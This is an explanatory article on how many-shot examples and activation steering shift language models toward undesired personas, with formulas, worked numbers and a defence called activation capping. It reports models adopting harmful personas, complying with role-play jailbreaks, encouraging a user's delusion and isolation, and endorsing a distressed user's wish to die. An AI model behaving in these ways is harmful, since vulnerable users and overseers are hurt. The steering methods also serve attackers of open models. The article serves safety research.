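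Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The training lowered the prior probability of harmful answers and of three undesirable personality traits. With enough examples, the fitted probability of each behaviour still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. They conclude that the training changed how readily the model adopts these behaviours but did not remove its ability to learn them from context.

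That conclusion depends on the Bayesian law being a good description, but other curves fit about as well. The table gives the typical error of each law as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better. The last column averages seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters.

| Law | Artificial data, whole curve | Artificial data, predicted from the first 5% | Real models, whole curve |
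|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Power, finite at n = 0 | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

Most of the differences on real models are not statistically significant. The Bayesian law best predicts the rest of a curve from its beginning, which is what forecasting a switch requires, but this advantage comes from the small models trained on artificial data. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the fits don't prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

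The errors are also calculated from probabilities rather than their logarithms, so missing a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand hardly affects the score, although such a rise could matter a great deal for safety. Bigelow and colleagues, whose N\* comes from a related Bayesian model, fit log-odds instead.

### Whether newer models still follow the curve

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may be less easily led by examples. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The models had to solve arithmetic problems, with instructions to ignore a part of the prompt that contained worked examples with wrong answers, such as the correct result plus one. The models copied the error more often when there were more examples,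 but for any given number of examples, the error rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more.

The results were less clear for harmful requests. Examples succeeded less than 5% of the time on the standard requests and up to 25% on a reworded set, where more reasoning did not obviously lower the success rate. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about which answers broke the rules. They reported success rates without fitting a power law, so it is unclear whether reasoning raises the intercept, flattens the slope or adds a floor.

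Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found large differences between models in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave each model examples of reckless advice, usually eight, then asked unrelated questions to see whether the recklessness would spread to other subjects. This would be a broader change than repeating the behaviour in the examples. When the examples were financial advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 31% of the time and Grok 4.1 11% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers. However, those three models produced only 32 answers per condition, so a true rate of several percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

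Gemini's rate stayed at about 40% with two, four or eight financial examples, then fell to 27% with 16 and 8% with 64, partly because the model refused more often in longer contexts. This is very different from the many-shot curve, but Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for these tests, so they can't tell whether the drop came from the number of examples, their content or the length of the prompt.

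The way the advice appeared in the context had a much clearer effect. Gemini's rate fell from 31% to below 1% when the same text was presented as documents to consult instead of as earlier answers by the assistant. In another test, the prompt included an instruction to continue the preceding pattern. Grok gave misaligned answers 35% of the time when the financial advice was in the assistant's own earlier messages, but only 1% of the time when it came from an outside tool. Gemini's rate differed little between the two. Where a passage comes from can therefore matter a great deal, but neither a simple count of examples nor the attention formula accounts for it.

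In Bayesian terms, bad advice in a document can be seen as weak evidence about how the assistant behaves, and bad advice in the assistant's own earlier replies as strong evidence. An example's weight would then depend on its format, so a curve fitted to one format could not be used to predict N\* for another.

None of these studies gives a slope for a model released in 2025 or 2026, so they can't show whether current training flattens the curve or only raises it. Outside researchers often can't measure the slope. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google's models because Google did not provide token probabilities. A test that finds no undesired answers with eight examples doesn't show whether the curve is flat either, since Claude 2.0 also looked safe with five.

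## How activation steering moves the switching point

The curves in the previous section depend only on the number of examples in the context. Bigelow and colleagues add the strength of a steering vector as a second input and combine the two in a single formula for the log-odds of undesired output. The formula gives the switching point N\* at any steering strength, so the effect of steering can be expressed as a number of examples.

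### Building a steering vector

The simplest way to make a steering vector needs only two prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes running a model on one prompt that represents a quality, such as love, and another that represents its opposite, such as hate, then subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's. But any two prompts also differ in other ways, and the vector includes those differences too.

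Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Their method, called CAA for short, has four steps:

1. Take a multiple-choice question in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Make two copies, each ending with the letter of a different answer.
2. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter.
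3. Subtract the vector for the opposite answer from the vector for the behaviour.
4. Average these differences over all the questions.

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. If the first question gives (5, 2) for the behaviour and (2, 1) for its opposite, the difference is (3, 1). If the second gives (1, 0) and (0, 3), the difference is (1, −3). The steering vector d is the average of these differences, (2, −1). Subtracting the average for the opposite from the average for the behaviour gives the same result.

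When the model answers a new question, the program adds m·d to the residual stream at the same layer. With m = 0.5 and d = (2, −1), a vector of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), and later layers compute from the changed vector. Panickssery and colleagues added d at every token position after the user's prompt.

In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering worked best at layer 13 and the layers next to it. Activations for the two kinds of answer began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the network, so there was little to steer in earlier layers.

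A steering vector can also capture an answer's letter instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then tested the same vectors on questions with the letters reassigned. In one arrangement, steering moved the scores by an average of 3.07 towards the old letter and 0.97 away from the intended meaning, across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect appeared mainly in later layers, and on a different dataset steering followed the meaning more than the letter.

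Bigelow and colleagues' experiments are less exposed to this problem. They built their vectors from yes-or-no questions about personas, and "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so the effect of the answer word should largely cancel out. They also steered no later than about halfway through each network, at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B.

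### One formula for steering and examples

Bigelow and colleagues start from Bayes' theorem, as Arora and colleagues did. The log-odds of undesired behaviour D over desired behaviour B therefore equal the prior log-odds, before the model reads any examples, plus the evidence from the context.

For the evidence, Bigelow and colleagues count mismatches. If all N examples show the undesired behaviour, none of them conflicts with D and all of them conflict with B, so the evidence for D should grow in proportion to N. But the many-shot power law suggests that later examples add less than earlier ones. If the contribution of the nth example is A·n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the total for N examples is approximately

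A·N^(1−α) / (1 − α) = γN^(1−α).

With α = 0.5, four examples provide twice as much evidence as one, and 100 provide ten times as much. With α = 0, every example counts equally, as in Arora and colleagues' law.

This step is plausible but not proven. In the finished formula, −ln P for the undesired answer eventually falls faster than any power law, so the formula does not reproduce the curve that the discount came from. The evidence for the formula therefore has to come from how well it fits.

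For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds depend on the residual stream v through a dot product, w·v plus a constant, where w points in the direction of the behaviour. Replacing v with v + m·d changes this to

w·v + m(w·d) + constant.

The added term is m times a fixed number, a = w·d. If w is (0.8, −0.4) and d is the vector (2, −1) from the example above, a is 2. Because the term does not depend on v, steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the context contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as a change in the prior.

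Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, support the same linear effect with a different argument. In their simplified model, which has learned its training data perfectly, steering with strength m multiplies each token's probability by exp(m·M) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. M measures how much more likely the token is after prompts that show the behaviour than after the contrasting prompts. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore change in proportion to m.

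Putting the parts together gives the joint model:

log-odds of D = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

- **a** is the change in log-odds per unit of steering strength.
- **b** is the log-odds with no steering and no examples.
- **γ** is the evidence from the first example.
- **α** sets how quickly further examples lose value.

The probability of the undesired answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)). (One equation in the paper has these signs reversed, which would make undesired answers rarer as examples accumulate.)

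The formula only adds its terms together, so it would fit equally well if the steering term were called evidence rather than a prior. A good fit therefore shows that the two effects add in log-odds, but it can't show that steering changes something inside the model that is properly called a prior.

### Calculating N\* at a given steering strength

At the switching point the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives

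N\*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Take a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The exponent is then 2, so N\* is (6 − 2m)²:

- Without steering, N\* is 6² = 36 examples.
- At m = 1, which steers towards the undesired behaviour, it is 4² = 16.
- At m = −1, which steers away from it, it is 8² = 64.

The same amount of steering removes 20 examples in one direction and adds 28 in the other, because later examples carry less evidence and more of them are needed to offset it. At m = 3, N\* reaches zero, and the undesired answer is as likely as not without any examples. The formula doesn't apply above m = 3. At m = 4 it would give (−2)² = 4, although the undesired answer is already the more likely one with an empty context.

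Steering has a larger proportional effect on stricter limits on the undesired answer's probability. With these numbers, that probability reaches 1% after about 2 examples without steering and about 12 at m = −1. This is a sixfold increase, while N\* less than doubles.

In principle, four measurements are enough to forecast N\* before anyone has seen a switch. Suppose the log-odds are −6 with no steering and no examples, and −4 at m = 1 with no examples. This gives b = −6 and a = 2. Suppose also that, without steering, the log-odds are −4 after 4 examples and −2 after 16. The evidence is then 2 after 4 examples and 4 after 16, so it doubles when the number of examples quadruples. This gives α = 0.5, γ = 1 and a forecast of 36 examples, even though the undesired answer's measured probability never exceeded 12%. But the forecast is sensitive to measurement error. If the last measurement had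 been −1.5 instead of −2, N\* would be 26.

### Why the change looks abrupt

The table shows the probability of the undesired answer for the same values of a, b, γ and α.

| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Each step down or to the right adds two units of log-odds, but the change in probability ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to 38 points. Going from m = 0 to m = 1 barely changes the probability with no examples in the context, but raises it sharply with 36. Someone who tested a steering vector only on short prompts could badly underestimate its effect in a long conversation.

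This table is a small phase diagram, which shows which behaviour dominates under each combination of conditions. The 50% entries form the boundary, with undesired answers less likely above it and more likely below it. A small change in either the examples or the steering has the most effect near the boundary. Using more steering and fewer examples, or the reverse, can reach almost any point on it.

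The probability changes smoothly in the formula, although Bigelow and colleagues describe the resulting shifts as sudden and dramatic. With these numbers and no steering, the number of examples must increase from 16 to 64 to raise the probability from 12% to 88%. How sudden the change seems depends on the size of a and γ, and on whether a graph shows the number of examples on a logarithmic axis.

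### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The last two are not necessarily harmful, but a chat model is unlikely to express them. Each persona's dataset had 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

They tested 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, at 29 steering strengths between −3 and 3. For each of the 725 combinations, they averaged the model's answer probabilities over 100 random sets of examples and questions. They then fitted the formula's four parameters to these averages, separately for each model and persona. To check the predictions, they repeatedly left out about three neighbouring strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values.

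| Test | Correlation with answer probabilities | Correlation with N\* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already favours | 0.87 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, swapped sentiment labels | 0.96 | not reported |

The 70-billion-parameter model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. In the sentiment test, the examples gave financial news the wrong label out of three, such as "negative" for positive news. Llama-3.1-8B needed many more examples to learn this rule than to adopt a persona, but the formula still fitted well. The formula fitted worst for traits the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science or music.

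These are strong results for a formula with four parameters, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the tested strengths were only 0.1 apart, so predicting the answers at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 usually meant interpolating between 0.3 and 0.7, which many smooth surfaces could do. The formula had to extrapolate only at the ends of the range, and never to a new persona or model.

A correlation can also be high despite important errors. If every predicted N\* were twice the observed one, the correlation would still be perfect. Many of the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, so most of the agreement comes from predicting those two regions correctly.

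Older results from Panickssery and colleagues provide a separate check on whether the effects of text and steering add. They combined steering with system prompts (standing instructions) in Llama 2 13B Chat. One behaviour they tested was corrigibility, which here means accepting changes to oneself. Without a system prompt, steering at m = 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%. With a prompt that encouraged corrigibility, steering raised it from 79% to 93%. The second increase is about half as large in percentage points, but both increases are 1.3 in log-odds, as the joint model predicts.

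With a prompt that discouraged corrigibility, however, the probability rose only from 53% to 59%, or 0.2 in log-odds. These figures come from 50 questions, and instructions may work differently from examples. Still, the figures suggest that the effects of steering and text do not always add when they push in opposite directions, as they do when a developer steers against a harmful context.

### Where the formula stops working

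The effect of steering is linear only over a limited range. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was linear at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the three harmful personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. At much larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer approached 50%, even with many examples in the context. A model that ignored the question and always answered "Yes" would also score 50%, because "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model was undecided.

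Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, found a similar pattern using a psychopathy test and the same layers of Gemma and Qwen. The log-odds first changed linearly with steering strength, then curved and levelled off. They suggest that strong steering pushes activations outside the region that later layers learned to handle, and they add a term to the formula that weakens the effect as m grows. N\*(m) is therefore reliable only at strengths where someone has checked that the relationship is still linear.

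Like the power law, the formula describes averages. If one question has b = −4 and another has b = −8, with the other parameters as before, they switch at 16 and 64 examples. At 36 examples, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, which average 50%, so N\* for the average probability is 36. A developer who relied on that figure would miss that the first question had switched 20 examples earlier.

Steering may not shift every question by the same amount. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) examines how models interpret weaker words, such as whether they take "some" to imply "not all". Steering at a fixed strength raised the average rate of such interpretations in all four models tested. But the items' order under steering had no significant correlation with their original order, which would have been preserved if steering had added the same amount to each item's log-odds.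 The task does not involve harmful output, but it shows that steering can have a regular effect on the average and irregular effects on individual prompts.

Considering only two outcomes is another simplification. With more than two, a particular undesired answer can become more likely and then less likely as steering gets stronger. Suppose three answers have starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and M values of 0, 1 and 2 in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model. At m = 2, the middle answer rises from 9% to 32%. At m = 4, it falls to 14%, while the last answer reaches 84%. A developer who tracked only the middle answer might conclude that stronger steering had made the model safer. The log-odds between any two answers still change linearly with m.

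The derivation also assumes that the directions for different behaviours are nearly perpendicular, so that steering one behaviour does not affect the others. A follow-up study, *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), contradicts this. In it, Llama-3.1-8B rated the emotions in short stories after each sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of these side effects correlated (0.65) with how close the emotions were in the model's pattern of ratings. The ratings also rose and fell with the plot, so the number of sentences could not have predicted them. Ordinary conversations are more like stories than lists of matching examples, which makes N harder to define outside an experiment.

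Models may represent some things along a curve rather than a straight line. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers whose averages ranged from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The model's internal states for different averages lay along a curve. Steering in a straight line from 300 towards 700 brought the average of the model's predictions to 500, but the predictions were spread much more widely than they should have been. Steering along the curve largely avoided this.

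Bigelow and colleagues used only CAA, which had no clear effect in Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. They suggest that the model may represent the personas non-linearly or hardly at all, or that CAA failed to find the right vector. They also built vectors from prompts that already contained several examples, expecting a clearer signal. But after they rescaled all the vectors to the same length, the multi-example vectors had a weaker effect than those built from a single question. They have no explanation for this.

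### Comparison with the attention formula

The joint model and Johnson and Huo's attention formula both describe a competition between desired and undesired output, but they answer different questions.

| | Attention formula | Joint log-odds model |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Desired units the model writes before its first undesired one (n\*) | Undesired examples in the context when both answers are equally likely (N\*) |
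| What it needs | Internal vectors for the context, B and D | Answer probabilities at several numbers of examples and steering strengths |
| Fitted parameters | None | Four for each model and behaviour |
| Main tests | Three questions, seven models without safety training | Five personas, three instruction-trained models |
| Effect of desired text in the context | Can bring the switch forward | Delays the switch |

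If the attention formula worked reliably, it would be more useful than the joint model, because it requires no earlier measurements of the undesired behaviour. The joint model is supported by much better evidence, from language models closer to those people use. But using it requires first measuring how a language model responds to examples and steering, and the result applies only to that language model and behaviour.

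In both accounts, the effect of steering is linear in its strength, m. Adding m(D − B) to the context vector C raises Johnson and Huo's x = C·(D − B) by m|D − B|², and the other account has the term a·m. An experiment that varied only steering strength would therefore do little to show which account is better.

Desired text is a better test because the two models can predict opposite effects. In the joint model, desired examples count as evidence against D. If a context has U undesired and V desired examples, the evidence term is γ(U − V) / (U + V)^α. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, adding 16 desired examples to an empty context lowers the log-odds from −6 to −10. Bigelow and colleagues derived this more general form but used only contexts in which every example showed the target persona. In the attention formula, desired text has the opposite effect whenever B·D is larger than B·B, because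 each desired unit reduces the prompt's lead.

An experiment to separate them could use an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

1. Calculate B and D from sample phrases, and choose questions for which the attention formula predicts a delayed switch.
2. After each question, insert between 0 and 32 desired sentences as the beginning of the model's own reply.
3. Measure the log-odds of a fixed undesired next sentence against a fixed desired one.
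4. Repeat the test with neutral sentences of the same length, in case length alone has an effect.

As desired sentences accumulate, the log-odds should rise and cross zero near the calculated n\* if the attention formula is right, but fall if the joint model is right. The inserted sentences would need varied wording, and D would have to mean a false or harmful statement, not just repetition. Otherwise, a small model that got stuck repeating itself could seem to support the attention formula.

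## Steering as a safeguard: strength, side effects and capping

Steering away from an undesired behaviour raises N\*, but developers can't always rule out a switch by steering more strongly, because strong steering also damages the rest of the model's output. For some behaviours and models, no steering strength changes the behaviour while keeping the model usable.

### Choosing a strength

In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, M is high for tokens that fit the steered concept. As the steering strength m grows, the few tokens with the highest M take probability from the rest, so most tokens become more likely up to a peak and then less likely. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. This leaves a useful range of strengths in which unrelated words are already becoming less likely but many related words are still likely. Beyond that range, the model repeats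 the same few words. The peaks also differ between prompts, so no single strength is ideal for all of them.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the overall damage by cross-entropy, the average of −ln P for the token that actually comes next in a text. For small m, it rises by about

½ · V · m²,

where V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. If V is 0.04, the loss is 0.02 at m = 1, 0.08 at m = 2 and 0.18 at m = 3. Each further unit of strength therefore does more damage, although it shifts the log-odds by the same amount. There is no term in m alone because the theory assumes a perfectly trained model. Its cross-entropy is already at its minimum, where the curve is flat.

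In a real transformer, the damage eventually levels off, but only because the prompt no longer affects the output. The model normalises the residual stream before scoring the next token, so at very large m the steering vector outweighs everything else in it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the initial curve and the plateau when they steered models of many sizes and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

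They suggest choosing a strength in two steps:

1. Find the largest strength at which the model still works, before it puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens or ignores the prompt.
2. Within that range, choose the strength that makes the concept most common without exceeding a set loss of quality, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

This rule is meant for steering towards a concept. A developer steering away from one would look for the strength that makes the undesired behaviour rarest within the same limit. The rule shortens the search, but the developer still has to measure the behaviour and the damage at several strengths.

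### The inverted U and the comparison with prompting

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including punctuation habits, deception and impersonating Marie Curie. They used steering strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the target behaviour, how coherent they were and how relevant they were to the question. As strength increased, the behaviour score rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths.

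In the theory, the concept's total probability keeps rising with m. The trait score probably falls because a judge cannot recognise a trait in a reply that no longer makes sense. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw something similar in a few of their tests, where strong steering produced mostly punctuation.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the same model which character to play.

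| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting for general tendencies and much worse for characters that require knowledge. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can change how a model speaks but cannot supply facts about Marie Curie's life. Steering also scored lower than prompting on relevance (44 versus about 80) and coherence (49 versus about 88). These averages seem to include strengths well past the most effective one, so a carefully chosen strength would probably lower the scores less.

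For misalignment behaviours, a higher score means the model was more deceptive or manipulative. The scores of 71.3 and 69.4 therefore measure how well each method brings out bad behaviour, and they don't show that steering suppresses it as well as an instruction would. The result is more directly relevant to attacks on open models, where anyone can add a vector. Steering raised the score for hallucination (making things up) by over 60 points more than prompting did.

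*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to adapt models, rates steering with simple difference vectors above prompting for reliability. It gives prompting a mixed rating because small changes in wording can alter the result. Steering has a similar weakness, since its effect depends heavily on the steering strength, the target behaviour and the model. It has a clearer advantage over fine-tuning, because it doesn't change the model's parameters and a developer can switch it off at any time.

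Bas and Novak found no easy way to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. The distance between the positive and negative examples barely correlated with steering success (−0.05). For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples allowed stronger steering before output quality collapsed.

### What steering costs in capability

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on accuracy loss, then looked for the most effective steering within it. Raj tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose a layer, then the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping accuracy losses on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested these settings unchanged on new questions.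 A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with any usable steering | Passed on new questions | Share of those steered | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a limit of 1 point, not steering was the best choice for more than half of the combinations. Most of the failures came from lost accuracy, since 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour. The test was strict. Raj required the lower end of a 95% interval to stay within the limit, so with at most 1,500 questions per benchmark, some harmless settings will have failed by chance. The benefit was also modest, as steering moved the average probability of the targeted answer by 12 percentage points across all the selected settings.

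The limits protected only the three benchmarks that Raj used to select the settings. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10 points. That estimate is rough because Raj used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, with larger rises under stronger steering, as the theory predicts.

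The behaviours themselves did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol score open-ended replies from 0 to 4 for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and steering against hallucination appeared to make it slightly worse. A developer who had tested these vectors only on multiple-choice questions would have expected both to work. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one reply was still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens. All 12 occurred in Llama 3.1, when Raj was steering refusal down or hallucination up.

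### Predicting whether steering will work on a prompt

A steering strength that works on average can still do nothing on some prompts or ruin the reply on others. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies with three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, combining 150 concepts with 50 prompts at many strengths. GPT-5-nano labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept was missing), over-steered (the reply no longer answered the prompt coherently) or successful.

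As strength increased, under-steering became less common and over-steering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, including many that were far too weak or too strong, only 11–23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a small change in strength, while others had a wide range that worked. This range also varied with the prompt, but less. Surface features such as emojis were harder to steer than tone or persona.

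Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the first six tokens of a reply. They generated these tokens with steering, ran the same tokens through the model without it and compared the internal states at several layers. Because the text was identical, any difference came from the steering. A classifier trained on these differences scored about 0.8 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones, on a scale where 1 means that it identified all three outcomes perfectly. (These scores are for difference-of-means vectors. Predictions for another type of vector were less accurate.)

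Over 75% of the classifier's predictive information came from the first two tokens. The direction in which steering moved the internal state was more informative than the distance. If later layers turn the change away from the steering vector, the concept may never reach the output, even if the change is large.

The classifier recognised about 90% of over-steered replies but misclassified 20–37% of successful ones as under-steered. An automatic system that raised the strength whenever the classifier predicted under-steering would sometimes raise a strength that was already right. The classifier is more useful for choosing which strengths to test. Using it this way, Fan and colleagues found a working strength for about 98% of the prompts and concepts where an exhaustive search found one, while generating 11% as many tokens. They mostly tested concepts of style and subject, and the method remains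 untested on harmful behaviour.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

The vectors so far each represent a single behaviour, but a model can go wrong in many ways that a developer has not listed. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the normal character of a chat model, so that they could detect any departure from it. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the direction in four steps:

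1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions. This gave 1,200 replies per role.
2. They collected replies to the same questions with no role, or with an instruction to behave normally.
3. A judge model removed replies in which the model had not fully adopted its role. For each remaining role, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the replies.
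4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average for normal replies.

The result is the Assistant Axis. A large dot product between the model's current state and this axis (a high projection) shows that the model is in its usual character.

The Assistant Axis is close to the main direction along which the roles differ. Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The leading direction had consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The order of the roles along this direction was almost the same in all three models.

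Steering along the axis changed behaviour as expected. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name and life story, and strong steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply with harmful requests in role-play prompts.

Part of the axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues added it to versions of Gemma and Llama that had no chat training and had them complete sentences that began with phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often, and religious callings less often.

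### Which conversations move a model away from it

Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with another language model playing the user. All three models stayed close to their usual character when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although no user was trying to bypass the models' safety training. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

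These kinds of user message typically came before a low projection:

- demands that the model reflect on its own nature or describe its experiences
- emotional disclosures by a vulnerable user
- requests for creative writing in a particular voice

Technical questions, requests for edits and tasks with a clear end kept the projection high.

The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. The model's state seems to follow the current message more than it builds up over time. In Johnson and Huo's regression, earlier undesired content was the stronger predictor, but they predicted labelled behaviour rather than an internal state. The latest message also contains clues about the kind of conversation it comes from, so some of the 53–77% may reflect the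 conversation's overall subject.

A low projection does not always lead to harm. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave each model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, and models playing the demon gave many more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful, so keeping the model there can work as a safeguard even though the axis does not measure harm.

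### The capping rule

Activation capping changes the model's state only when its projection falls below a floor. At each chosen layer, Lu and colleagues replace the residual stream vector h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the floor.

Suppose the floor is 5. If the projection is 3, then 3 − 5 = −2, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, and the rule adds 2v. This raises the projection to 5 and leaves everything perpendicular to the axis the same. If the projection is 8, then 8 − 5 = 3, the minimum of 3 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. Although the method is called capping, it sets a lower limit here because low projections are the problem. For a direction that represents something undesired, replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper limit.

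To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues compared several percentiles of the projections from the normal and in-character replies they had collected earlier. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. They also had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and used layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen and 56–71 of 80 in Llama. They report capping results only for these two models.

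### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65–89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% when the question was asked without the role. Capping cut the number of harmful answers by nearly 60%. If the same reduction applies across that range, roughly 26–35% of the prompts still produced harmful answers with capping.

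Capping did little measurable harm to performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. However, Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the layers and the floor, which probably makes the results look a little too good. In Raj's experiments, many settings that met a strict limit during selection failed on new questions.

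They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages with capping switched on:

- **Insider trading.** A prompt made Qwen play a broker who deals in illegal information. With capping it still took the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.
- **Delusion.** A user came to believe that they were awakening a conscious AI. Without capping, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even after hearing that the user's family was worried. With capping, it was more cautious about its own consciousness and did not encourage the belief.
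- **Isolation.** A user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and began to withdraw from other people. Qwen promised to be there forever. With capping, it offered support and gently suggested contact with others.
- **Suicidal thoughts.** Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the message as a sign of serious distress.

These replays are encouraging because three of the four conversations involve gradual changes that a check of single messages could easily miss. But the examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often capping succeeds. In a real conversation, the user would also have responded to the capped model's different replies.

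In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen partly recovered without capping. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the runs. Apparently, ordinary tasks can sometimes bring a model back to its usual character.

### Effects on ordinary requests

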